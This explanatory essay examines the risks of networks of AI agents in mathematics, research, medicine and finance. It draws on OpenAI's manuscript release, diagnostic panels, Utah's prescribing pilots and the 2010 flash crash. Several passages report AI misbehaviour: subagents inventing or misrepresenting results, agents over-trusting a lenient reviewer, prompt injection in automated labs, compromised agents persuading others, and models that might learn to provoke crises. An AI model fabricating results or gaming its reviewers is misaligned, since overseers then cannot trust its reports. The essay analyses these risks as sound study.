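On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it hadn't released. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The manuscripts cover 372 families of related results, and the average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. One manuscript claims to settle a question about operator algebras that had been open since the 1940s.

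Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's release come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but also some errors, possibly serious. Michael Douglas of Harvard thinks the release began a new era for mathematics, while Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the writing AI rubbish.

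OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within 24 hours of releasing 722, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It also revised 14 others. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the withdrawn manuscripts and affected two related papers, which is a small example of a cascade.

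A Lean proof guarantees only the statement in its code, which may differ from the one in the paper. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, together with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the written solution and the Lean proof don't match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, but the computer never checked the written argument.

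The manuscripts are weak evidence for agent networks because, if OpenAI is right, one capable model was enough to produce nearly all of them. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Sutherland advises treating this as unverified until others can reproduce the results with the model.

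Reuters reported in September 2026 that Anthropic credited its model Claude with helping to discover a novel enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen replied that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude, according to the New York Times article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). How much credit Claude deserves is hard to assess because it depends on what the group shared and what Claude added. Neither claim shows that the work needed more than one agent.

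### Good engineers, poor researchers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test. They took a research question from each of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for the model, additional money for computing, and the ability to delegate to subagents. Those researchers then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

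The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote two complete papers. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with sensible ideas, close to the authors' own first attempts, but dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents mostly added caveats and carried on. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

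Two papers are a small sample, and the authors knew that an AI had written the work they graded. The researchers also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. They repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had similar problems, but companies have since released stronger models. The result still bears directly on Amodei's prediction, because he expects better researchers to speed up discovery, and these agents lacked judgement even with extra subagents.

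Kirgis and colleagues provide rare evidence of how often a fault passes from one agent to another. They found five cases in which a subagent invented or misrepresented a result. The main agent, which had instructions to double-check, caught all five. This is encouraging, but five cases are too few to show that such faults rarely get through. If each false result had a 45% chance of getting through, the main agent would still catch all five about one time in 20.

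### How a false result could spread

OpenAI took about a day to withdraw the three manuscripts. If other agents had been building on them, with each result taking three hours, a chain of work could have been eight steps long by then. Withdrawing the manuscripts wouldn't correct the later work. Someone would have to trace which results depended on the manuscripts, which is harder when agents reword each other's findings and add errors as they do.

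Checking by other agents may not help if they use the same sources. In Co-Scientist, the Generation agent could base a hypothesis on a false paper, and the Reflection agent could then approve it because it searches the same literature. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge the risk of passing on erroneous findings. They also note that their agents have little access to failed experiments, which might expose such a mistake.

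When an agent reaches the same conclusion as a laboratory, the agreement is strong evidence only if the agent hadn't already seen the laboratory's work. This can be hard to establish from outside, as the enzyme dispute and an argument over Navier–Stokes show. In the Navier–Stokes case, Infobae reports, two mathematicians alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, and OpenAI denied it.

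The volume of work is a problem even if most of it is right. If each of the 372 families has one main result, about 216 of those results have no Lean proof. A specialist who needed two weeks to check each one would take more than eight years, while the model needed about 1,100 hours for all 372 and could run many problems at once. Mathematicians can hope that Lean will take over more of the checking, but biologists have no equivalent because somebody has to do the experiment.

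Human review was unreliable before agents added to the load. In 2014 and 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues recount that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A company that submits enough AI-written papers can therefore expect some to be accepted by luck.

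AI reviewers might take on some of this work. In Kirgis and colleagues' test, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. But both papers were bad, so the test couldn't show whether it would have recognised a good one. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its recommendations too much weight. An agent that can choose among reviewers may learn to trust the most lenient one.

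Automated laboratories would turn bad instructions into physical actions. Amodei expects AI to control laboratory robots or tell people which experiments to run, and Gottweis and colleagues hope eventually to connect Co-Scientist to automated equipment. An agent that misread a unit, or followed a prompt injection hidden in a document, could then ruin samples or start a hazardous procedure. It could also produce wrong measurements that looked genuine, and other agents might give these more weight than a hypothesis because they came from an experiment. In the leukaemia work, oncologists reviewed the agents' 30 suggestions before any were tested in the laboratory. Skipping that review would save time, but oncologists are the people best placed to notice an absurd request.

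### Bengio's objection

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks science and medicine can get the benefits of AI without agents. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and answer questions with estimates of its uncertainty, but wouldn't pursue goals in the world. Researchers could ask it which hypothesis best fits their data and then decide what to do.

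The laboratory results so far fit this view fairly well. Co-Scientist is a network of agents, but the oncologists used its output, a ranked list of suggestions. Mathematicians similarly need a proof they can check, whether or not an agent wrote it. A system without goals could in principle supply either the list or the proof.

The best reply is in Amodei's essay. He expects the large gains to come from an AI that does nearly everything a biologist does, including designing and directing experiments, and he explicitly rejects treating AI as only a data analysis tool. If people have to approve and carry out every step, they slow the project down. A system that only answers questions would leave people to do work such as the engineering in Kirgis and colleagues' test. Such a system is also easy to turn into an agent. A short program would be enough if it asked a Scientist AI for the next experiment,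 had a robot perform it and reported the result back.

Bengio's objection is therefore strong for hypotheses and proofs but weaker for long series of experiments. Amodei's reply, however, justifies only using agents inside a laboratory, not connecting them in a hyperconnected network. A laboratory could let an agent run experiments overnight and still have a scientist read the results before other laboratories' agents could use them.

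## Agent networks in medicine

The agents that companies now sell to hospitals, insurers and pharmacies could together handle most of a patient's path through the health system. One would ask about symptoms and book an appointment, others would suggest a diagnosis and write the prescription, and the hospital's billing agent would settle the claim with the insurer's. They would have to exchange records across all these organisations. If clinicians also stopped approving the steps that affect treatment, the network would come close to being hyperconnected.

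Companies are already testing some of the links in medical agent networks. In *CVS Health, Cigna and Abridge collaborating with OpenAI to test computer-use agents*, Landi (2026) reports that these three companies and Ambience are testing OpenAI's agents on referrals and prior authorisation, in which an insurer approves a treatment before the patient receives it. The agents navigate record systems and insurers' websites much as staff would.

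### Agents in use in 2026

Most agents that hospitals use at scale do office work. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems scale AI agents*, Intermountain Health, which has 33 hospitals, uses one agent to sort IT support requests (over 150,000 in five months) and others to confirm or reschedule appointments. Mass General Brigham hasn't broadly deployed autonomous clinical agents. IBTimes UK's *Health Care Coverage Is Now Decided by AI* cites a 2024–25 survey in which 84% of US health insurers used AI for sensitive work such as prior authorisation, though the figure covers all AI, not only agents.

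Utah has gone furthest on the clinical side. In January 2026 it launched a pilot in which an agent made by Doctronic renews prescriptions. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) explains that the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against the company if it kept to a contract with safety and privacy protections. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the early results. Three more pilots followed in October. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) and HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) cover them. The last two rows of the table are companies outside Utah's scheme that automate prior authorisation. The descriptions are the companies' own, from an announcement by PrescriberPoint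 (2026) and LA Times Studios' *How Clinical Intelligence Eliminates Health Plan Friction*.

| Company | What its AI does | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renews prescriptions for about 190 drugs | A physician checks every renewal at first, later 10% of cases, then a random sample |
| Nolla Health | Prescribes eight acne medicines for the skin | A physician checks the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance, the next 400 patients' weekly after they have gone out, then at least 10% once a month |
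| August AI | Refills existing prescriptions for stable adults | A prescriber checks refills in advance, and in later phases only afterwards |
| Expect Fitness | Assigns diagnosis codes and drafts pelvic floor exercises | A physical therapist checks the plans in the first phase |
| PrescriberPoint | Answers insurers' questions from the patient's record | A clinician approves the answers |
| Cohere Health | Handles administrative work for 17 health plans | People keep control of critical decisions, according to the company |

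### Microsoft's panel of five doctors

Networks that diagnose patients have mostly been run on test cases. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) announced that Microsoft's MAI-DxO had correctly diagnosed up to 85% of a set of difficult cases, more than four times the rate of experienced physicians. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) explains how the system works.

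One language model plays a panel of five doctors. Dr. Hypothesis lists the three most likely conditions and updates their probabilities after each finding. Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that would best distinguish between them, while Dr. Challenger looks for contrary evidence and for tests that could disprove the leading diagnosis. Dr. Stewardship argues for cheaper tests, and Dr. Checklist checks that test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent. After a debate, the panel asks a question, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis.

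The researchers turned 304 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a game. The player starts with two or three sentences about a patient. A separate model, the Gatekeeper, has the full case and reveals a finding only when the player asks for it. If the player orders a test that isn't in the published case, the Gatekeeper makes up a plausible result. Another model judges the final diagnosis.

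| Player | Correct | Average cost of visits and tests |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| OpenAI's o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Panel running on o3, with a budget | 79.9% | about $2,400 |
| Panel running on o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several such panels, with another to pick the answer | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Most of the panel's lead over the physicians comes from the model, since o3 alone was nearly as accurate as the panel. The difference of 3.3 points between o3 and one panel without a budget wasn't statistically significant. The panel's clear advantage was its lower cost. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Alone, o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and reached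 the right diagnosis for $795.

The comparison also favoured the AI. All 21 physicians were generalists, facing cases that they would often have referred to a specialist. The researchers reasonably barred them from using search engines or other outside sources, because the cases are online, but doctors look things up at work. And none of the 304 patients was healthy, so the test can't measure how often MAI-DxO would find a disease in someone who has none. Nori and colleagues acknowledge all this and say their results don't establish that the system works in the clinic.

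Later research gives panels only limited support. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026), a review, finds that they have no consistent advantage over strong single models on benchmarks. *AI Consilium* (2026) warns that when a panel does better, the interaction between its members may not be the cause, because researchers usually change several other things at once. It calls for comparisons that use equal amounts of computing. *MDIA* (2026), a paper by the developers of a multi-agent pipeline, reports that the pipeline scored about 0.62 on a benchmark of professional medical questions, against 0.58 for their single-agent version. *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026) found that councils of models helped, especially when the individual models were below the frontier. MAI-DxO also produced larger gains for weaker models. The case for small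 panels may therefore weaken as models improve, but hospitals and insurers will still have reason to link their agents, because each has information that the other needs.

### Trials with patients

*GraphDx* (2026), a more recent diagnostic framework, was also tested against MAI-DxO on simulated patients. The recent trials with real patients tested a single AI assistant, not a network.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a trial in Kenya that randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who treat patients after a three-year diploma, to work with or without an AI assistant that commented on their notes. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the uncertainty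 ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher. Expert reviewers did rate the AI group's recorded diagnoses and treatment plans as better.

An earlier study of the same clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), reported 16% fewer diagnostic errors across 39,849 visits. Both findings can be true, because most primary care patients recover regardless of what is written in their notes, and an assistant that comments on notes may improve the notes more than the care.

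*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AMIE, which chats with patients before an appointment, at a Boston clinic. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one for 90% of 100 patients. A physician watched every chat live and never had to stop one. But the doctors had AMIE's list before they saw the patient, which may have influenced the final diagnoses that the researchers used to judge its accuracy. The doctors' treatment plans were also more practical and cost-effective than AMIE's.

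A single OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors on cases that included real emergency patients, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026). But people who asked AI about symptoms by themselves made no better decisions than those who used methods such as an internet search, according to a randomised trial described in Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients* (2026).

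Diagnosis is also only part of medical work. *PhysicianBench* (2026) tested agents in a medical record system on 100 long tasks drawn from real consultations. The best agents completed 46% of the tasks, and only 28% reliably over repeated attempts. An agent at that level needs a clinician working with it, though companies have released stronger models since the test in May 2026.

### Three diagnoses from one model

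A hospital might hope to do without the clinician by asking several agents and taking a majority vote. Suppose that three diagnostic agents each err in 10% of cases, and that the vote is wrong whenever at least two of them err. If their errors are independent, the vote is wrong with probability

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

If three diagnostic agents are each wrong for 10% of patients and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong for 280 patients in 10,000. In 270 of those cases one agent disagrees, which gives a doctor a reason to check, and in only 10 are all three wrong together. If the agents share a foundation model and always err together, the vote is wrong for 1,000 patients, the same as with one agent. In this common-cause failure, all 1,000 wrong diagnoses are unanimous, so no disagreement warns the doctor.

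Real agents fall between the two, depending on how strongly their errors are correlated. Agents running on the same model don't always make the same mistakes. When Nori and colleagues combined several runs of their panel on o3, the error rate fell from 18.1% to 14.5%, about four-fifths of its original level.

Using different models helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The correlation was substantially higher for models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. It was also higher for more accurate models, so models are making more similar mistakes as they improve. That study wasn't specific to medicine, but *From Small to Large* (2026) gives indirect medical evidence. On 3,076 medical questions, a majority vote of twelve models was right 88.0% of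 the time, and the best single model 88.3%. Even the best committee the researchers could pick with hindsight reached only 89.4%. Three models that were each right just 80% of the time would do slightly better than that if their errors were independent. Weak members also lower a vote's accuracy, so overlapping errors aren't the only possible explanation for the committees' results, but they are probably a large part of it.

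### A false allergy

Errors can also spread from one medical agent to the next. Suppose a patient tells a hospital's intake agent that penicillin once upset her stomach, and the agent records this side effect as an allergy.

1. **The record.** A clinician has to approve the agent's note. One who asks what happened will delete the allergy, while one who approves a stack of notes at the end of a shift may not.
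2. **The prescription.** Months later she has an infection that penicillin would cure. The prescribing agent chooses a more expensive antibiotic. Software that compares prescriptions with recorded allergies raises no alarm, because the new drug fits the record. A doctor who reviews the prescription could still ask her about the allergy.
3. **The insurer.** The insurer's agent asks why she needs the expensive drug, and the hospital's agent cites the allergy. The insurer approves the drug and adds the allergy to its own file.
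4. **The pharmacy.** A pharmacist who asks about allergies might hear the stomach story. But the drug is safe for someone with a penicillin allergy, so nothing prompts the question.
5. **The next hospital.** Its agent finds the allergy in the first hospital's record and in the insurer's file, and treats the two entries as confirmation. An allergy test would settle the matter, if anyone thought to order one.

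Most of these checks exist to stop patients from getting drugs they are allergic to, so a false allergy passes through them easily. *Agentic AI in medicine* recommends that every item in an agent's memory be traceable to its source, which would let the second hospital see that both entries came from one conversation.

The harm to this patient is small. The total harm would be much larger if an update made the intake agent at hundreds of hospitals record every side effect as an allergy. A missing allergy entry can be worse than a false one, because a patient may then get a drug they are allergic to.

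### Separate records and tired reviewers

Separate record systems would keep the false allergy from spreading beyond the first hospital, but they also keep true allergies from reaching other hospitals. Doctronic's agent relies on a record of the drugs that pharmacies have dispensed, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) notes that this record doesn't reliably include allergies. The memorandum adds that pharmacists often find discrepancies in patients' medication when they move between hospitals, doctors and pharmacies. Separation therefore causes some errors while containing others. It also may not last, because Cohere Health sells software to link insurers' departments, and agents that can use any website don't need the hospital and the insurer to have compatible systems.

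Regulation slows the connection of agents more deliberately. Before Nolla's software could write prescriptions, Utah had to set aside its law requiring a licensed prescriber. The state's medical licensing board called for suspending the Doctronic pilot, but the state kept the pilot and dropped two drugs. According to HealthDay, August AI and Expect Fitness need written approval before they reduce human oversight. There is little regulation at the national level, and *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that industry groups have been writing their own guidance in the absence of federal rules.

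Liability gives companies a reason to check, if they can't disclaim it. Doctronic's terms of service said it couldn't be held liable for malpractice and capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Utah's AI office proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewal decisions.

The remaining safeguard is the clinician who signs off, but clinicians who come to rely on an agent may check its work less. PrescriberPoint reports that clinicians accepted 94.5% of its agent's 1,289 answers to insurers without changes. In the most complex case, the clinician accepted all 163 of the agent's answers. At the average rate, the clinician would have changed about nine. The agent may have done unusually well on this case, or the clinician may have stopped reading closely.

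In the Kenyan trial, by contrast, clinical officers often did not follow good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the AI's most serious alerts and rated about 92% of the advice as safe and appropriate, but the officers followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases. The experts thought 72% of the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified. People who ignore an agent's good advice will probably ignore some of its bad advice too, so a reluctant workforce slows the spread of errors but loses most of the benefit.

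In Utah, physician review of the renewals recommended by Doctronic's agent is designed to decrease. During the first five months, reviewing physicians approved 91% of these renewals. A second physician reviewed the rest, and for about 3% of all recommended renewals, neither physician was satisfied with the information the agent had gathered. If that rate holds, 1,000 recommended renewals will include about 30 such cases, and a 10% sample will contain about three of them.

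Spot checks are better at revealing a fault that affects many patients at once, but they can be slow. If a bad update caused errors in 5% of 1,000 acne prescriptions in a month, a reviewer who read 100 of them would probably find about five errors and report the problem. By then, some of the 50 affected patients could have been using the wrong cream for four weeks.

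## The 2010 flash crash and agents in finance

Trading programs react to each other within thousandths of a second, whereas a bad update to a prescribing agent could go unnoticed for weeks. These programs took part in the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen. No news explained the fall or the recovery. The programs were much simpler than today's AI agents, but they belonged to many firms and acted on each other's trades, so the crash is a real example of the kind of cascade imagined in the July 2028 story.

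### Thirteen minutes of selling

*May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* is the official account of the crash. It is by staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. Share indices were already down more than 4% that day when, at 2:32 p.m. in New York, the fund manager Waddell & Reed began to sell 75,000 E-minis, futures contracts that track the S&P 500 share index. The sale, worth about $4.1 billion, was meant to protect shares the firm held against a further fall.

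A program carried out the sale, aiming to sell 9% of the number of contracts the whole market had traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. If the market traded 20,000 contracts in one minute, the program would try to sell 1,800 in the next. If trading rose to 100,000, it would try to sell 9,000. This makes sense when heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers, but trading is also heavy when many traders are trying to sell at once.

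Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs hold contracts only briefly and try to end the day holding almost none. Others were arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets. The arbitrageurs bought the cheap E-minis and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall in prices from the futures market to the stock market.

The high-frequency traders couldn't absorb a sale of this size. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, uses records of every E-mini trade to follow different types of trader. The high-frequency traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and slower market makers never held more than 1,500. Meanwhile, long-term investors were trying to sell about 30,000 more contracts than other long-term investors wanted to buy.

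The fast traders began trading contracts with each other. In the 14 seconds up to 2:45:27, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200, according to the SEC and CFTC staff. This trading counted towards the volume that set the pace of Waddell & Reed's program. By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050, under 1% of the number at the start of the day.

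At that moment the exchange's computer paused E-mini trading for five seconds under a safeguard called Stop Logic. Many investors leave stop orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a chosen level, and one such sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. Stop Logic pauses trading if a chain of stop orders would move the E-mini by more than six index points. Traders can still add, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then sets a new starting price.

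Trading resumed at 2:45:33, and the E-mini soon began to rise. By 3:08 it was almost back to its level before the fall.

### The stock market kept falling

Many individual shares and exchange-traded funds (funds that trade like shares) kept falling after the futures had started to recover. Private investors' stop orders were still arriving, but many buyers had left the market. Some orders met only "stub quotes", placeholder prices that dealers post without expecting anyone to accept them. Shares in Accenture, a consulting company, had cost about $40 but briefly traded at one cent. Someone paid almost $100,000 for a single Apple share. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level.

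Exchange-traded funds were affected most. Preliminary slides from the SEC (2010) listed 326 affected securities, 227 of them exchange-traded funds, although such funds made up only about a tenth of all securities traded.

Pauses were less effective in the stock market. The New York Stock Exchange halted automatic trading in Procter & Gamble at 2:45:52, but brokers' systems sent orders to other exchanges, where the price continued to fall until 2:47:15. This account comes from CME Group, which runs the E-mini market and had an interest in showing that its pause had worked better. Still, the difference makes sense, because all E-mini trading happens on one exchange. A pause there stops everyone, whereas a pause at one of several stock exchanges diverts the selling to the others.

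US regulators later introduced pauses that halt trading in an individual share on every exchange at once. But on 24 August 2015, more than 1,200 of these pauses made exchange-traded funds harder to price, because trading in the shares they held kept stopping.

SIPRI's essay uses the crash as a precedent for AI agents and puts its cost at about $1 trillion. The market value of US shares did fall by roughly that much, but nearly all of it came back within half an hour. The lasting losses were much smaller and fell on people who sold near the bottom. Exchanges cancelled trades more than 60% away from the earlier price, so investors who sold Accenture shares for a cent got them back, but those who sold at half price did not.

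### Cause or amplifier

The SEC and CFTC staff blamed the crash on a nervous market and one very large sale by a program that ignored the price. CME objected that the 75,000 contracts sold were only 1.3% of the 5.7 million traded that day, and less than 9% of the volume while the program was running. But much of that volume was fast traders selling to each other. The sale was enormous relative to the number of contracts that buyers were willing to keep, which is a better comparison.

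In 2015 the US authorities also blamed Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, whom they accused of spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel, to mislead others about supply or demand. In *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) examined order records down to the millisecond. They found a build-up of sell orders far from the current price in the hour before the crash, as spoofing would produce, but such orders had almost no effect on later prices, on that day or on others. They concluded that Sarao probably didn't cause the crash and that the large sale, in that day's conditions, was enough to explain it. They couldn't rule out that some trading programs had reacted to his orders by leaving the market, because the programs' code is secret.

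The role of the high-frequency traders is harder to settle, and Kirilenko and colleagues described it differently in successive versions of one paper. In May 2011 they concluded that these traders didn't trigger the crash but made it worse. In May 2014 they wrote that the traders contributed to it by demanding immediate trades ahead of everyone else. In the final version, published in the *Journal of Finance*, they emphasised that the traders' pattern of trading did not change when prices fell.

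These findings are compatible, because a trader can do the same thing every day and still make a rare crash worse. On the three days before the crash, high-frequency traders made about 34% of all sales in which the seller accepted a waiting buyer's price, but 55% of those made just before the price dropped a step. They were good at selling to the last buyers at a given price before it fell. On an ordinary day other buyers soon step in, but on 6 May there were hardly any left. Shortly before the pause, the high-frequency traders also sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, as prices fell sharply.

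Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, offer suggestive evidence that arbitrage between markets broke down. Arbitrageurs normally bring buyers from the stock market to the futures market, so when they stop, a large seller has to rely on the buyers left in the futures market. If this is right, the links between the markets spread the fall to shares while they worked, and their failure made the futures fall further.

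None of these explanations requires a program to have malfunctioned. Waddell & Reed's program followed its instructions, and as far as anyone knows, the fast traders' programs did too. A firm that tested its own program in isolation might have found nothing to fix.

### What language models change

A language model usually needs seconds to produce an answer, so it can't compete with programs that trade in thousandths of a second. But the steep part of the crash lasted four and a half minutes, long enough for an agent that takes ten seconds per decision to make 27 decisions. An agent can also write or adjust a faster program and let it do the trading.

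Language models are also more flexible than programs like Waddell & Reed's, which could not determine why trading had become so heavy. An agent with the same order could have noticed that buyers were disappearing and waited until the next day. Other agents might have checked the news, found nothing wrong with Accenture and bought its shares long before they fell to one cent.

AI agents that research companies could make flash crashes less likely by adding to the number of "fundamental" traders, who buy when they think something is cheap. In a simulation by Aldrich and colleagues, the chance of a flash crash depends on the ratio of fast traders who use up existing orders to fundamental traders. But the agents help only if they stay in the market, and if most of them run on one foundation model that responds to a sudden fall by withdrawing, they could all leave together.

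Early experiments give some support to both hopes and fears. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee had language models repeat classic laboratory studies of herding, in which people may copy earlier traders instead of using their own information. The models copied less than people had, but they could be made to herd when the researchers explicitly guided them to maximise profit and copying was the profitable choice. Alejandro Lopez-Lira's *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025) put models into a simulated stock market as value investors, trend followers and market makers. The models kept to these strategies, and the market produced bubbles as well as sensible prices.

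Both experiments differ greatly from a real market, where firms would give their agents private data, risk limits and different instructions. Lopez-Lira's result suggests that instructions strongly affect how agents behave. A thousand agents running on one model could behave quite differently from one another if a different firm wrote each prompt, but many firms may write nearly the same prompt, since they all want to make money and avoid large losses.

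In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI-based trading could lead firms to take increasingly similar positions and to act alike under stress, which would amplify shocks. It added that a model might learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely.

### Why more agents don't remove a shared error

Correlated errors, which made the three diagnostic agents' vote less reliable, limit a group of any size. Suppose that *N* agents each estimate what a share is worth. Each estimate has an error with variance *s*² (a measure of how widely the errors scatter), and any two agents' errors have correlation *r*. The variance of their average error is

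*s*²[*r* + (1 − *r*)/*N*].

The formula comes from adding *N* terms of *s*², one for each agent, and *N*(*N* − 1) terms of *rs*², one for each ordered pair of different agents, then dividing the total by *N*². As *N* grows, the second part of the formula shrinks towards zero, but the first part stays at *rs*².

| Number of agents | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00*s*² | 1.00*s*² | 1.00*s*² |
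| 10 | 0.10*s*² | 0.37*s*² | 0.82*s*² |
| 100 | 0.01*s*² | 0.31*s*² | 0.80*s*² |
| 10,000 | 0.0001*s*² | 0.30*s*² | 0.80*s*² |

With a correlation of 0.3, increasing the number of agents from 10 to 10,000 reduces the variance only from 0.37*s*² to 0.30*s*². Together, the 10,000 agents are about as accurate as three or four independent ones. A market with thousands of AI traders could therefore appear to have many independent opinions when it has very few.

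Nobody knows the value of *r* for trading agents. The earlier finding that models from one developer tend to choose the same wrong answers suggests that it is above zero, but that finding came from test questions rather than trades. The correlation may also change with market conditions. Agents that disagree about a stock in a calm market might all decide to sell it during a crash.

### The Federal Reserve economists' model

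In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) analyze how a shared model affects the worst losses. Nagaraj works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, and Lee, who also co-wrote the herding experiments, works at the Federal Reserve Board. Their monograph, dated 22 August 2026, is preliminary and gives their own views, not a central bank's assessment.

They separate each agent's losses into independent everyday errors and a shared shock that hits every agent at once. Suppose that everyday errors cost each agent $1 a week on average, and that there is a 1% chance each week that the shared model fails and costs every agent another $100. The expected loss is $2 per agent. Now take the worst 5% of weeks. The model fails in a fifth of them, so the average loss in those weeks is

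$1 + (0.01/0.05) × $100 = $21 per agent.

Adding more agents cannot bring the loss below that $21 per agent, because it averages out only the everyday errors. The figure is the same for ten thousand agents as for ten million. Without the shared failure, a very large group would lose close to $1 per agent even in its worst weeks.

Agents that react to one another can raise the floor on losses. If each agent's loss rises by 50 cents for every dollar that the others lose on average, all the figures double, and $21 becomes $42. In general, if each agent's loss rises by a fraction λ of the others' average loss, losses are multiplied by 1/(1 − λ). But without a shared shock, the same reaction only turns a steady $1 into a steady $2. Nagaraj and Lee therefore warn against assuming that communication between agents is a systemic risk in itself.

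The exception is when agents react to each other more strongly under stress. Suppose λ is 0.2 in calm weeks and 0.8 in a crisis. An everyday error of $1 then grows to $1.25 in calm weeks and $5 in a crisis. This happens to every agent at once, even though they share no model. Spreading the agents over different foundation models wouldn't help, because the crisis affects them all. Separating them into groups that don't all enter a crisis together would help, but traders in one market all watch the same prices.

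Agents that can write to each other give an attack another way to spread. An attacker who takes over one agent might infect others through software or persuade them with a plausible message. Suppose each compromised agent compromises an average of 0.7 others through software and 0.5 through persuasion. The attack would die out if it had only one of these routes, but together they total 1.2, so it can grow. A firm that blocked only the software route would lower the total to 0.5, and the attack would die out. Blocking software would not be enough if each compromised agent persuaded more than one other on average.

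These results come from models, and Nagaraj and Lee chose their own parameters for illustration. They say that estimating real ones is the main unsolved problem. Supervisors can't easily supply them. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the largest economies, reported that authorities lacked data and were still at an early stage in monitoring how financial firms use AI. The models show that adding agents can't dilute a shared failure if one happens, but a bank can't use them to find out whether the chance of one is 1% a week or 1% a century.

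### What a pause can and can't do

Nagaraj and Lee also describe cascades as a self-exciting process, in which each event temporarily raises the chance of another. Such models are called Hawkes processes. In a simple version, the rate of events at time *t* is

*b* + Σ *a*e^(−*d*(*t* − *tᵢ*)).

Here *b* is the background rate, and the sum runs over all earlier events, at times *tᵢ*. Each event raises the rate by *a*, and this increase then fades at speed *d*. One event directly causes *a*/*d* further events on average, which is the reproduction number again. The formula also gives their likely timing.

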